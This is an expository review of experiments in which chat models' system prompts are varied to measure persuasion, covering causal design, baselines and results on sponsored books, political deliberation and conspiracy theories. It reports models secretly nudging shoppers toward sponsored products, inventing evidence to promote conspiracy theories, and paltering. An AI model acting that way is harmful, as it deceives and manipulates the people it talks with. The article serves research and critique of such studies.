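# Persuasion experiments in which only a chat model's system prompt changes

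## How these experiments work and what a change of prompt measures

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, using statistical patterns from a great deal of earlier writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into chat models, which can hold a conversation, and sell access to them. Social scientists now use chat models in persuasion experiments. For example, a participant in an online survey talks with the model about the minimum wage, and the researchers check whether the participant's opinion has changed. In many of these experiments, the researchers use the model as its developer released it, without further training. They write different instructions for different groups of participants and compare the groups afterwards. Steering a model by instructions alone is known as prompt-only deployment. The comparison shows the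 effect of changing the instructions. It may also show how persuasive the model is, depending on what else the researchers varied.

### System prompts and training

The instructions go into a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and that the participant usually does not see. *System prompts*, an older piece of Anthropic documentation, gives a one-line example, "Respond only in Spanish." A persuasion researcher uses the system prompt to state which position the model should argue for, and perhaps how. The vocabulary differs between companies. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, a "system" message comes from OpenAI, and what researchers call the system prompt is a "developer" message from the customer whose software calls the model. OpenAI's rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's, so a researcher's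 prompt takes priority over anything the participant types but not over OpenAI's rules. The researcher may not know all of those rules, because OpenAI can insert system messages that developers do not see.

Training uses examples to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model behaves as it did before once the prompt is removed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In all three of their studies, they randomly assigned conversations to one of eight prompts. In some conditions they also trained open models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round, or trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most and used it to choose among 12 or 20 candidates at every turn. Both are forms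 of persuasion training, which aims to make a model more persuasive through further training or trained selection among replies.

Researchers often use prompts partly because they are easy to write and revise, whereas training takes data, computing power and usually access to the weights, which developers of the strongest commercial models tend to keep private. Hackenburg and colleagues could not fine-tune the closed models in their sample, so they used them without further training. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, add a methodological reason by likening a prompted model to a well-trained confederate, the actor who plays a scripted part in a laboratory study, except that the model can talk to thousands of people in a consistent tone and format. Prompt experiments are also relevant to policy because a campaign or a foreign influence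 operation with an ordinary account can write a system prompt too. The experiment therefore imitates what any paying customer could do, though not what a customer with the means to train a model could do.

### One trial from start to finish

The studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, follow the usual sequence. Participants come through Prolific, which recruits people for paid online research. Each participant passes a short writing test, consents, and gives some demographic details. The survey software picks a political issue at random. The participant answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains the answers in a text box.

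Random assignment then determines whether the participant has a persuasive conversation, which model conducts it, and which prompt the model gets. For example, the plain prompt tells the model to be as persuasive as it can without advising it how, while the information prompt asks for many facts and much evidence. The participant and the model then exchange messages for two to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. Afterwards the participant answers the same questions on the same scale, gives a reason for any change, and reads a debriefing.

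The persuasive effect is the average shift toward the side the model argued, relative to a stated comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues subtracted the mean final opinion of people who had no persuasive conversation from that of people who had one. Other studies use other comparison groups, which changes the figure. The studies need a comparison group because people's answers drift when a survey asks them the same question twice. Measuring opinions at the start still helps, since someone who starts at 80 will probably finish near 80. Adjusting for these starting opinions removes much of the noise they add to the comparison.

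Dropout and the choice of scale both affect how to read such figures. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final opinion, and the rate differed somewhat across conditions, which could bias the comparison between them. Hackenburg and colleagues filled the gaps with those participants' initial opinions and got substantively the same results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured agreement on a five-point scale and then recorded only whether a person supported the policy. An effect of 0.20 in their results is therefore a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of supporters, which is not directly comparable to a 10-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100.

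### Prompt contrast, model contrast and interaction

Let Y(m, p) be the average final opinion if everyone in the sample talked to model m under system prompt p. Higher numbers are closer to the side the model argued. Nobody talks to every model under every prompt, but because assignment is random, the average among the people who got a given combination estimates Y(m, p) for the whole sample.

Prompt contrast: Y(m, p1) − Y(m, p0)

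Model contrast: Y(m1, p) − Y(m0, p)

Interaction: [Y(m1, p1) − Y(m1, p0)] − [Y(m0, p1) − Y(m0, p0)]

A prompt contrast keeps the model fixed and changes the instructions. A model contrast does the reverse. The interaction is the amount by which the prompt contrast differs from one model to another. With invented numbers:

| | Plain prompt (p0) | Information prompt (p1) | Prompt contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
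| Model A (m0) | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| Model B (m1) | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Model contrast (B − A) | +2 | −5 | Interaction: −7 |

A researcher who tested only model A would report that asking for facts makes a chatbot more persuasive, while one who tested only model B would report the opposite. Averaging the two gives a gain of half a point, which describes neither model. Which model persuades better also depends on the prompt, with B ahead under the plain prompt and A ahead under the information prompt. The table is invented, but Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal in commercial models, where the information prompt helped some and hurt others. How to divide the credit in such cases is disputed.

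Suppose the comparison group, which has no persuasive conversation, averages 50. The four persuasive effects are then 8, 12, 10 and 7 points. If the comparison group had averaged 54 instead, each effect would be four points smaller, but the contrasts and the interaction would not change. A prompt contrast can therefore be large when both prompts persuade a great deal, or when one persuades a little and the other backfires.

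Interactions are harder to measure precisely than average effects. Suppose N participants are split evenly among the four cells, and final opinions within each cell have standard deviation σ. The standard error, roughly the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 2σ/√N for the prompt contrast averaged over both models and 4σ/√N for the interaction. With 4,000 participants and σ = 25, these are about 0.8 and 1.6 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average contrast takes four times as many people. This is one reason why a study with a single model, or with a few hundred participants per cell, provides little evidence about whether its prompt would work elsewhere.

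### What random assignment secures

Before the conversation, groups formed at random differ only by chance. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the assigned prompt caused the difference. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) list the assumptions this inference requires. Let Y_i(z) be the opinion person i would end up with under assignment z. The average of Y_i(z) − Y_i(z′) over all participants equals the difference between group means if the conditions are well defined, one person's assignment does not affect another's outcome, assignment is random, and every condition had some chance of being assigned. For system prompts, Fresh and Shin add that the chatbot must work the same way for everyone, which it would not if it carried over memories from earlier participants.

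The design estimates an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned a prompt whether or not the model followed it. Fresh and Shin show that this can differ greatly from the effect of the conversation itself. In their hypothetical study of civility, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange within a few messages, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Only the troll has a rude conversation, and people who defuse rudeness may well hold different political opinions to begin with. Comparing the rude transcripts with the polite ones would therefore mix the effect of rudeness with differences between the people who escalate it and those who defuse it.

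The same difficulty affects attempts to identify what persuaded people by reading transcripts. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies and related the ratings to opinion change. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had the strongest positive association. But a chatbot may well propose a petition because the participant is already being persuaded, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the association as causal for reasons of this kind. Randomly assigning the prompt does not solve this problem, because the calls to action were not randomly assigned.

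A prompt contrast for one model also does not establish that another model would respond alike, as the invented table shows. It does not measure the model's persuasive capacity either, meaning the largest effect the model could produce in that setting under the best instructions available. In the notation above, capacity is the maximum of Y(m, p) over all available prompts p, minus the mean of the comparison group. A study tries only a handful of prompts, so apart from chance error its results are a lower bound on capacity. Across the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the plain prompt moved opinion by an average of 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60. If they had tried only the plain prompt, they would have missed the additional two points. They also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combinations in their data at 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition,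 but those combinations include the choice of model and persuasion training, so the gap does not measure what better wording can achieve.

### Why one changed sentence changes many things

A system prompt affects opinion only through the text the model writes, and a new instruction usually changes more than one property of that text. A treatment that changes several things at once is called a bundled treatment, and its effect cannot be credited to any one of them. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues report that under the information prompt, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of prompt with later models and found more sources and numbers but fewer appeals to moral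 values. Any of these changes could have moved opinion, and so could the length or topic of the replies.

The bundling arises because a language model reproduces associations between words in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept can also change others that go with it. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, consider a researcher who asks a model to write candidate biographies with and without military experience, to learn whether voters prefer candidates who have it. In the real biographies they use as their example, the candidate with a military background also differs from the one without in education and family, and the texts differ in length and detail. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, likewise show that naively comparing texts with and without a feature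 gives a substantially biased estimate of its effect.

The effect of a prompt that forbids a behavior is no easier to interpret than the effect of one that requests it. One way to test whether facts matter is to forbid the model to use them and see whether it persuades less. Chen and colleagues object that the ban may make the model worse in general, so a drop in persuasion would partly reflect clumsier conversation.

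Researchers can check for some of this. Argyle and colleagues, who compared four ways of persuading with GPT-4, converted every participant's text into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. The full texts formed separate clusters by condition, while one-sentence summaries of the core argument largely overlapped. This is decent evidence that the strategies differed in presentation and not in the position they defended. But one-sentence summaries don't show how many facts a message contained or whether they were true, and these are what the information prompt turned out to change.

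Statisticians have proposed several ways of separating the effect of one feature of a text from the effects of its other features. Imai and Nakamura extract the internal numerical representation from which the model generated each text and use it to adjust for everything in the text except the feature of interest. This requires an open model and assumes that the feature can change while the rest of the text stays the same. Their basic design also uses finished texts rather than conversations, though *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) lists a later extension by the same researchers to sequences of treatments. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising within the conversation by having the software draw the next message at random from a set of alternatives at a chosen turn. This identifies the effect of a message at that point in that kind of conversation, but it doesn't separate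 the effects of the message's tone, content and length.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording, alongside the reply a user saw, another reply that the system could have produced for the same user at the same moment, and the relative probability of the two. Averaged over many users, these pairs give the effect of, for example, the friendlier replies the system actually produces, including the effect of whatever else tends to accompany friendliness. They argue that a company needs this combined effect when deciding how to steer its chatbot. The same argument applies to comparing system prompts. A randomised experiment measures the combined effect of everything the information prompt changes in the replies, which is what someone deciding whether to deploy that prompt wants to know. Testing the theory that facts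 change minds also requires separating the effect of the facts from the effects of the other changes.

A randomly assigned prompt can be used as an instrument to estimate the effect of a feature of the replies, provided the prompt affects the outcome only through that feature. Athey and colleagues mention this use of a changed system prompt, noting that an instruction to be friendly raises friendliness on average but not in every reply. It is doubtful that the information prompt meets the condition, because it changed the accuracy of the claims as well as their number, and either could affect opinion.

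### A different conversation for every participant

Two participants who typed the same words to the same model under the same prompt could get different replies, because a chat model computes probabilities for possible next fragments of text and then draws from them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a paper on using models as stand-ins for survey participants, treats an output as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the inputs and the settings that govern the draw. In a conversation, the randomness in one reply carries forward, because each reply affects what the person writes next, which affects the following reply. The same system prompt can therefore produce many different conversations, and Y(m, p) is an average over the distribution of those conversations as well as over people.

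In older persuasion research, everyone in a condition often read the same message, so a result could depend on quirks of its wording. Argyle and colleagues point out that a model varies the wording from person to person while keeping the content and tone roughly constant, so the average doesn't depend on one researcher's choice of phrase. However, no single transcript shows what the treatment was, and two prompts with the same average effect may have produced quite different conversations.

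The symbol m has to refer to a specific release of a model, because releases with the same product name can differ in how much they persuade. In their third study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. OpenAI had changed the model's later training but, as far as outsiders can tell, not its scale. Compared with the control group, the older release moved opinion by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. A direct comparison put the gap at 3.50 points, while the information prompt's average advantage over the plain prompt, across all their studies, was 2.29. An unrecorded update can therefore matter more than the instruction under study. If an update happens halfway through an experiment, random assignment still spreads both releases evenly across the prompts, so the difference between prompts remains valid as an average over the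 two releases, but a comparison with last year's results does not.

A usable record of an experiment includes the dated version of the model, the full text of the prompt, the sampling settings and the dates of the conversations. Even with this record, a later team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Athey and colleagues note that providers keep many old versions available for a time, but not all of them. Experiments inside a company's own chat app are also harder to document. According to Lawfare, the system prompts that companies write for their own products can change rapidly, and while Anthropic publishes its prompts, other laboratories keep theirs private.

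## Telling the model to persuade or not to persuade

The simplest experiment compares a model instructed to persuade with the same model without that instruction. The persuasive prompt is easy to write, but the control prompt is harder to choose because a model with no persuasive task still writes something that may change people's minds. Researchers who study shopping can largely avoid this problem by picking the product to promote at random, but those who study politics can't, because a model may lean towards one side of an issue before anyone instructs it.

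### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software picked a random fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited people no better than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

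One group used a search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else chatted with a shopping assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For each request, the assistant retrieved five books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. In the placement version, the sponsored book came first and the system prompt told the model to ignore the sponsorship. In the persuasion version, the prompt told the model to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to disclose this. The labelled version kept the nudging but warned participants in advance, added "Sponsored" labels and required the model to disclose sponsorship. In the subtle version, the prompt told the model to nudge people without their noticing.

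| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Chat, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chat, subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Using chat instead of search raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, a difference chance could easily produce. The persuasion prompt raised it by another 34.4 points (95% interval 25.4 to 43.3, corrected for multiple comparisons). Under that prompt, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it in superlatives and tied it to the shopper's stated tastes. They rarely gave it demonstrably false praise. They also attached caveats to the other books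 or described them flatly. The caveats predicted a sponsored choice better than any other tactic, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so the link may not be causal.

Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion condition reported bias, about twice the rate with placement alone. Those who did usually named the right books, since 80.1% of the books they picked out were sponsored. The accuracy column in the table combines the two steps by scoring anyone who reported no bias as zero. Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, which is odd because the researchers had warned them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's advice. The researchers also asked whether people had noticed "any bias", which may have lowered the figure because a shopper might not use that word for promotion that the site openly declares.

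After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The share keeping it did not differ significantly between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar. This conclusion goes further than the result supports. Nearly two thirds of participants preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that many had little attachment to their choice in any condition. The catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so people steered from one title to another may have lost little. The data do count against a large drop in the share keeping their book under persuasion, since the interval for persuasion minus placement runs from −1.8 to +16.5 points. When the researchers then revealed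 which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, that share fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 with placement and by 1.2 with search.

### Which differences come from the prompt

Only some of these comparisons isolate a change of prompt. The search and placement conditions also differ in the interface and in the number of books displayed. The placement and persuasion conditions share an interface, and Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people to them in the same week of January 2026, so the 34.4-point difference between them comes from the change of prompt.

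The two prompts also differ in who wrote the book descriptions. The placement prompt told the model not to supply any, so shoppers read the catalogue's own text, whereas the persuasion prompt had the model describe every book. No condition combined model-written descriptions with an instruction to treat all books alike. This probably matters little for the size of the effect, because sponsorship was random and a model that wrote lively descriptions without regard to it would have helped all five books about equally. But the order to persuade worked largely through those descriptions, and it might have had much less effect if the model could only comment in the chat. The 34.4 points therefore measure the combined effect of telling the model to promote a product and having it write the descriptions.

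The persuasion and subtle conditions also share an interface, and persuasion was 20.5 points lower with the subtle prompt. Secrecy alone doesn't account for this drop, because the ordinary persuasion prompt already forbade disclosure. The subtle prompt added the aim of avoiding detection, asked for descriptions of similar length, and dropped a line encouraging the model to be explicit. Sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer than the others under the persuasion prompt, but only 29 words longer under the subtle one. In a statistical model by Salvi and colleagues, this difference in length accounted for more of the drop in persuasion than any other feature of style. Much of the drop may therefore come from the request for similar lengths, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied only that request.

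This comparison isn't randomized, because Salvi and colleagues recruited the subtle and labelled groups separately, in February. They used the same recruitment site and screening questions, and a slight difference in participants is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. It could more plausibly explain part of the 5.7-point gap between the persuasion and labelled groups. Those two groups also differed in the prompt, the labels and the warning all at once, and some models used the label to persuade by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

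The interval for the labelled condition runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues are right that the labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but the interval includes reductions that a regulator would care about. There is much stronger evidence that disclosure did not remove the effect, since people who were warned and saw the labels still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than the placement group.

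### Similar results from five models

Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models within any condition, and they conclude that the capacity for commercial persuasion belongs to current frontier models as a class. Their figures for each model, with about 80 people in each cell, support part of this conclusion:

| Model | Placement | Persuasion | Prompt contrast (points) |
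|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7% | 47.6% | +18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5% | 67.9% | +30.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 25.9% | 64.2% | +38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 62.5% | +41.5 |
| Qwen3 235b | 21.0% | 63.7% | +42.7 |

The instruction to persuade raised sponsored choices with all five models, and each increase is at least two and a half times its standard error, so a shop could expect the prompt to work with any of them. The models may still differ in how well they persuade. Under the persuasion prompt, the rate of sponsored choices was 20.3 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5 than with GPT-5.2, with an uncorrected interval from 5.3 to 35.4. The difference was not significant after Salvi and colleagues corrected for making 40 such comparisons (adjusted p = 0.144). The correction is sensible because a few of 40 comparisons will look striking by luck, but it also makes real differences harder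 to detect. With 80 people per model, the standard error of a difference is about 7.7 points. Even a single uncorrected test would need a true difference of about 22 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Whether the instruction's effect differs between models is even less certain. The difference between prompts was 23.8 points larger for Qwen3 than for GPT-5.2, with a standard error of about 10, and these were the two most extreme of the five models. GPT-5.2 was also the only model that sold more sponsored books with labels and a warning than without them (60.0% against 47.6%), which could also be due to chance. The experiment is large enough to establish the instruction's average effect, but too small to rank the models or show that they respond alike.

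### A model with almost no instructions

In the bookshop, there was no systematic reason for a model without a persuasive task to favour the sponsored title, but on political questions a model may favour one side without being told to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how people's support for political proposals changed after they discussed them with models close to their default settings. The system prompt contained only a one-sentence instruction not to disclose the model's name or developer. The 4,088 American participants rated their support for a set of proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the chat. The study covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, voting rules, climate policy and the design of chatbots, and used six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's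 Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1.

Three quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic. The rest talked about travel with a model whose prompt ruled out other subjects. The two groups therefore differed in system prompt, topic and participant instructions. The discussion group also received an editable opening message asking the model to be a "discussion partner", which gave the model a loose task but no side to argue.

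About 44% of the discussion group said that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the proposals about American politics and 1.30 on those about chatbots (9.4 and 13.0 if rescaled to 100 points). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.34 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for the plain prompt, because Hewitt and colleagues averaged the size of each person's change regardless of direction. If half the participants moved up by one point and half moved down by one, the average size of change would be 1 even though average opinion had not changed. Both averages also include the usual drift in answers between two surveys. The discussion group moved significantly more than the travel group, but Hewitt and colleagues describe the change as modest compared with that in studies where the model is instructed to persuade.

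The direction of the changes gives better evidence that uninstructed models influence opinions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes with the results of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, debates in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after a chat with a model (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). Random drift would not produce this association. The travel group did not show it, but that group was a third of the size, so an association would have been harder to detect.

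Hewitt and colleagues argue that resemblance to a deliberative poll is reassuring, because people in such polls change their minds through information and discussion. In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they add that a model could still move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. The influence is systematic whether or not it is good, so a researcher who uses an uninstructed model as a neutral baseline has to account for it.

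The influence may also vary with what a person already thinks. Opinions spread out slightly after the chats, whereas the deliberative polls had drawn them together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given answers people wanted to hear, but they did not test this, and the increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). They also found no overall significant differences between the six models. This is weak evidence that the models influence people equally, because each topic was tested separately, with roughly 43 people per model discussing it.

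### Choosing the zero point

When a default model moves opinion by itself, the apparent effect of an instruction depends on the comparison group. Let C be the average opinion in a group that has no contact with the model, p1 the instruction to persuade, and p0 the default prompt. Then:

Y(m, p1) − C = [Y(m, p1) − Y(m, p0)] + [Y(m, p0) − C]

The left side is the persuasive effect measured against the outside group. The first bracket is the prompt contrast, and the second is the influence the model has anyway. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured all the terms, although its 1,912 participants read texts and did not chat. Each participant read summaries of two episodes in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to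 ethnic studies departments. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o under one of three prompts. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after summaries with a liberal framing and 3.36 after summaries with a conservative one. The effect of each framing depends on the zero point:

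| Framing instruction | Compared with Wikipedia | Compared with default GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Conservative | −0.11 | −0.21 |

The liberal instruction appears nearly twice as strong as the conservative one when both are compared with Wikipedia, but only half as strong when both are compared with the default model. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because GPT-4o's default summaries had already moved readers 0.10 in the liberal direction. The liberal prompt therefore had less to add, and the conservative prompt first had to cancel that shift. The differences are small, and gaps of 0.10 are near the limit of what a sample of this size can detect. The default prompt also gave the model the role of a historian and teacher, but Shu and colleagues found the same liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries without this role.

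The choice of baseline matters much less in the bookshop. The share of people who chose a sponsored book, 61.2%, is 41.2 percentage points above the chance rate, 38.8 above the rate for search and 34.4 above the rate for placement. These differences are close together because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so the baselines differ by little more than the effect of listing a book first.

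In political experiments, the usual comparison group has no persuasive conversation. The measured effect includes the effect of the instruction, the model's default influence, and any effect of spending several minutes thinking about the issue or talking to a chatbot. Having the comparison group chat about another topic removes the effect of talking to a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues needed this because half of their topics concerned chatbots, and using one could itself have changed people's views of them. Giving the comparison group static text, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of information cards, removes some of the effect of reading about the issue, but its writers may have leanings of their own.

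A balanced chat is a better control, since both groups discuss the same issue with a model and only one of the models takes a side. But the balanced model also has an instruction, and hearing both sides may change people's minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed with them. Opposition therefore added 28 percentage points over the balanced chat, while agreement added only 2. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people.

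Using the same model with almost no instructions as the comparison removes the model's default influence and isolates the effect of the prompt. This comparison suits studies of a company that secretly alters an assistant people already use, because those people would otherwise have talked to the unaltered assistant. For a campaign that contacts voters who would not have discussed the issue with a chatbot, a group that has no conversation is the better comparison, because the model's default influence is part of what the campaign adds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared a covert instruction with an unmodified chatbot and an openly persuasive chat with a chat on an unrelated topic, so their two estimates have different baselines.

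## The same model told to argue opposite sides, or limited in what it may say

A researcher can avoid choosing a neutral baseline by having the same model argue one side to one group and the opposite side to another. In this mirrored design, the two system prompts differ only in the position the model has to defend. The model's fluency, the novelty of chatting with an AI and the attention people give to the issue therefore can't explain a difference between the groups.

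The design measures the combined force of the two prompts well, but it is less reliable for showing which side is more persuasive. Let e_for and e_against be the persuasion toward each side. Let D be the change that a conversation on the subject would bring about anyway, because people's answers drift or because the model leans one way by default. The average changes from before to after are then:

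Model argues for: e_for + D

Model argues against: −e_against + D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives e_for + e_against, because D cancels. Subtracting the size of the second change from the size of the first gives e_for − e_against + 2D, so a drift of 2 points would make two equally strong prompts look 4 points apart. Estimating D requires a third group, whose model discusses the subject without taking a side.

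Arguing one side can also be harder than arguing the other, even when the two prompts differ by only one word. One position may have more evidence behind it, and the model's training may make it defend one more readily than the other. Participants' starting views matter too, since someone who already agrees has little room to move. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model argue against whatever each participant already thought about a higher minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, so only opponents of a policy heard the case for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for these policies and by 11.8 when it argued against them, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that people who started with the conservative position, opposing the policies, may have been easier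 to persuade.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, dealt with the problem of starting views by recruiting undecided people. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 continued, and the researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory. One experiment changed more than the prompt, because its model had been further trained to remove its safeguards. The other three, with 2,904 people, used models as their developers supplied them.

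In the first of these experiments, 814 people talked to GPT-4o, which was prompted to argue either for or against a theory. The prompts were otherwise identical. Both told the model to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and invent evidence if that would help. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points (95% interval 10.3 to 13.4) when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) when the model argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so if the truth had an advantage, belief should have fallen more than it rose. The fall was about 1 point larger than the rise, and the upper end of the interval for that difference was 3.6 points.

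Costello and colleagues had no neutral group. They relied on earlier experiments in the same format, in which people who chatted with an AI about something else hardly changed their belief in the theory. This is good evidence that answers don't drift much by themselves, but it doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4o discussed the theory without taking a side, so part of D remains unknown.

The two prompts changed participants' beliefs by the same amount, but the claims in favor of the theories were much less accurate. Sonar Pro, a model with web access, rated 22.8% of them as false, compared with 4.5% of the claims against the theories. Even so, participants who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger, the information as newer and the tone as less adversarial than those who heard the case against. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly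 credible, so the arguments for a theory fit what they already partly believed.

### An instruction to say only accurate things

In the next experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues again used GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. The new prompts required the model to use "accurate and truthful arguments" whichever side it took.

| | Allowed to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
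|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, model argues for | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, model argues against | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims, model argues for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, model argues against | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Model carried out the task, for | 97% | 85.2% |
| Model carried out the task, against | 99% | 99.5% |

The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely affected its ability to debunk them. The promoting and debunking versions received the same instruction, so if it had made the model worse at conversation in general, debunking should have suffered as well.

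Some of the reduction came from the model carrying out its assigned task less often. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often drifting into arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the overall average was +4.6, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by roughly 7.8 points, still well short of 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but by this arithmetic about half of it would have occurred even if the model had always promoted the theory as assigned.

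The conversations in which GPT-4o complied are not a random subset, because it probably refused to promote the theories with the weakest case. Costello and colleagues therefore compared these conversations with debunking conversations about theories that the model would also have agreed to promote. Promotion still moved people 3.1 points less than debunking did, although the interval (0.1 to 6.1) barely excludes zero.

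The table's two columns come from separately recruited samples, and participants in the second were about 11 years younger on average. This probably matters little, since age did not predict how much people's views changed. Still, the gap between 4.6 and 11.0 comes from randomly assigning participants to prompts within one experiment, and the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 does not.

GPT-4o raised belief in the theories even in the quarter of conversations rated most accurate, by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction and 11.5 points without it. It could stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation.

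### Three newer models that complied and one that did not

The last experiment put the original prompts, with their permission to invent evidence, to four newer models. The 1,272 participants each talked to one of them. When the prompt told the models to promote the theory, the results were:

| Model | Change in belief | Carried out the task | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
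| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When the prompt told them to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat better at promoting conspiracy theories and Gemini at debunking them, but averaged over the three models, belief moved about 20 points in each direction. Claude promoted the theories at least as well as Grok with half the proportion of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that models that lie more are more persuasive.

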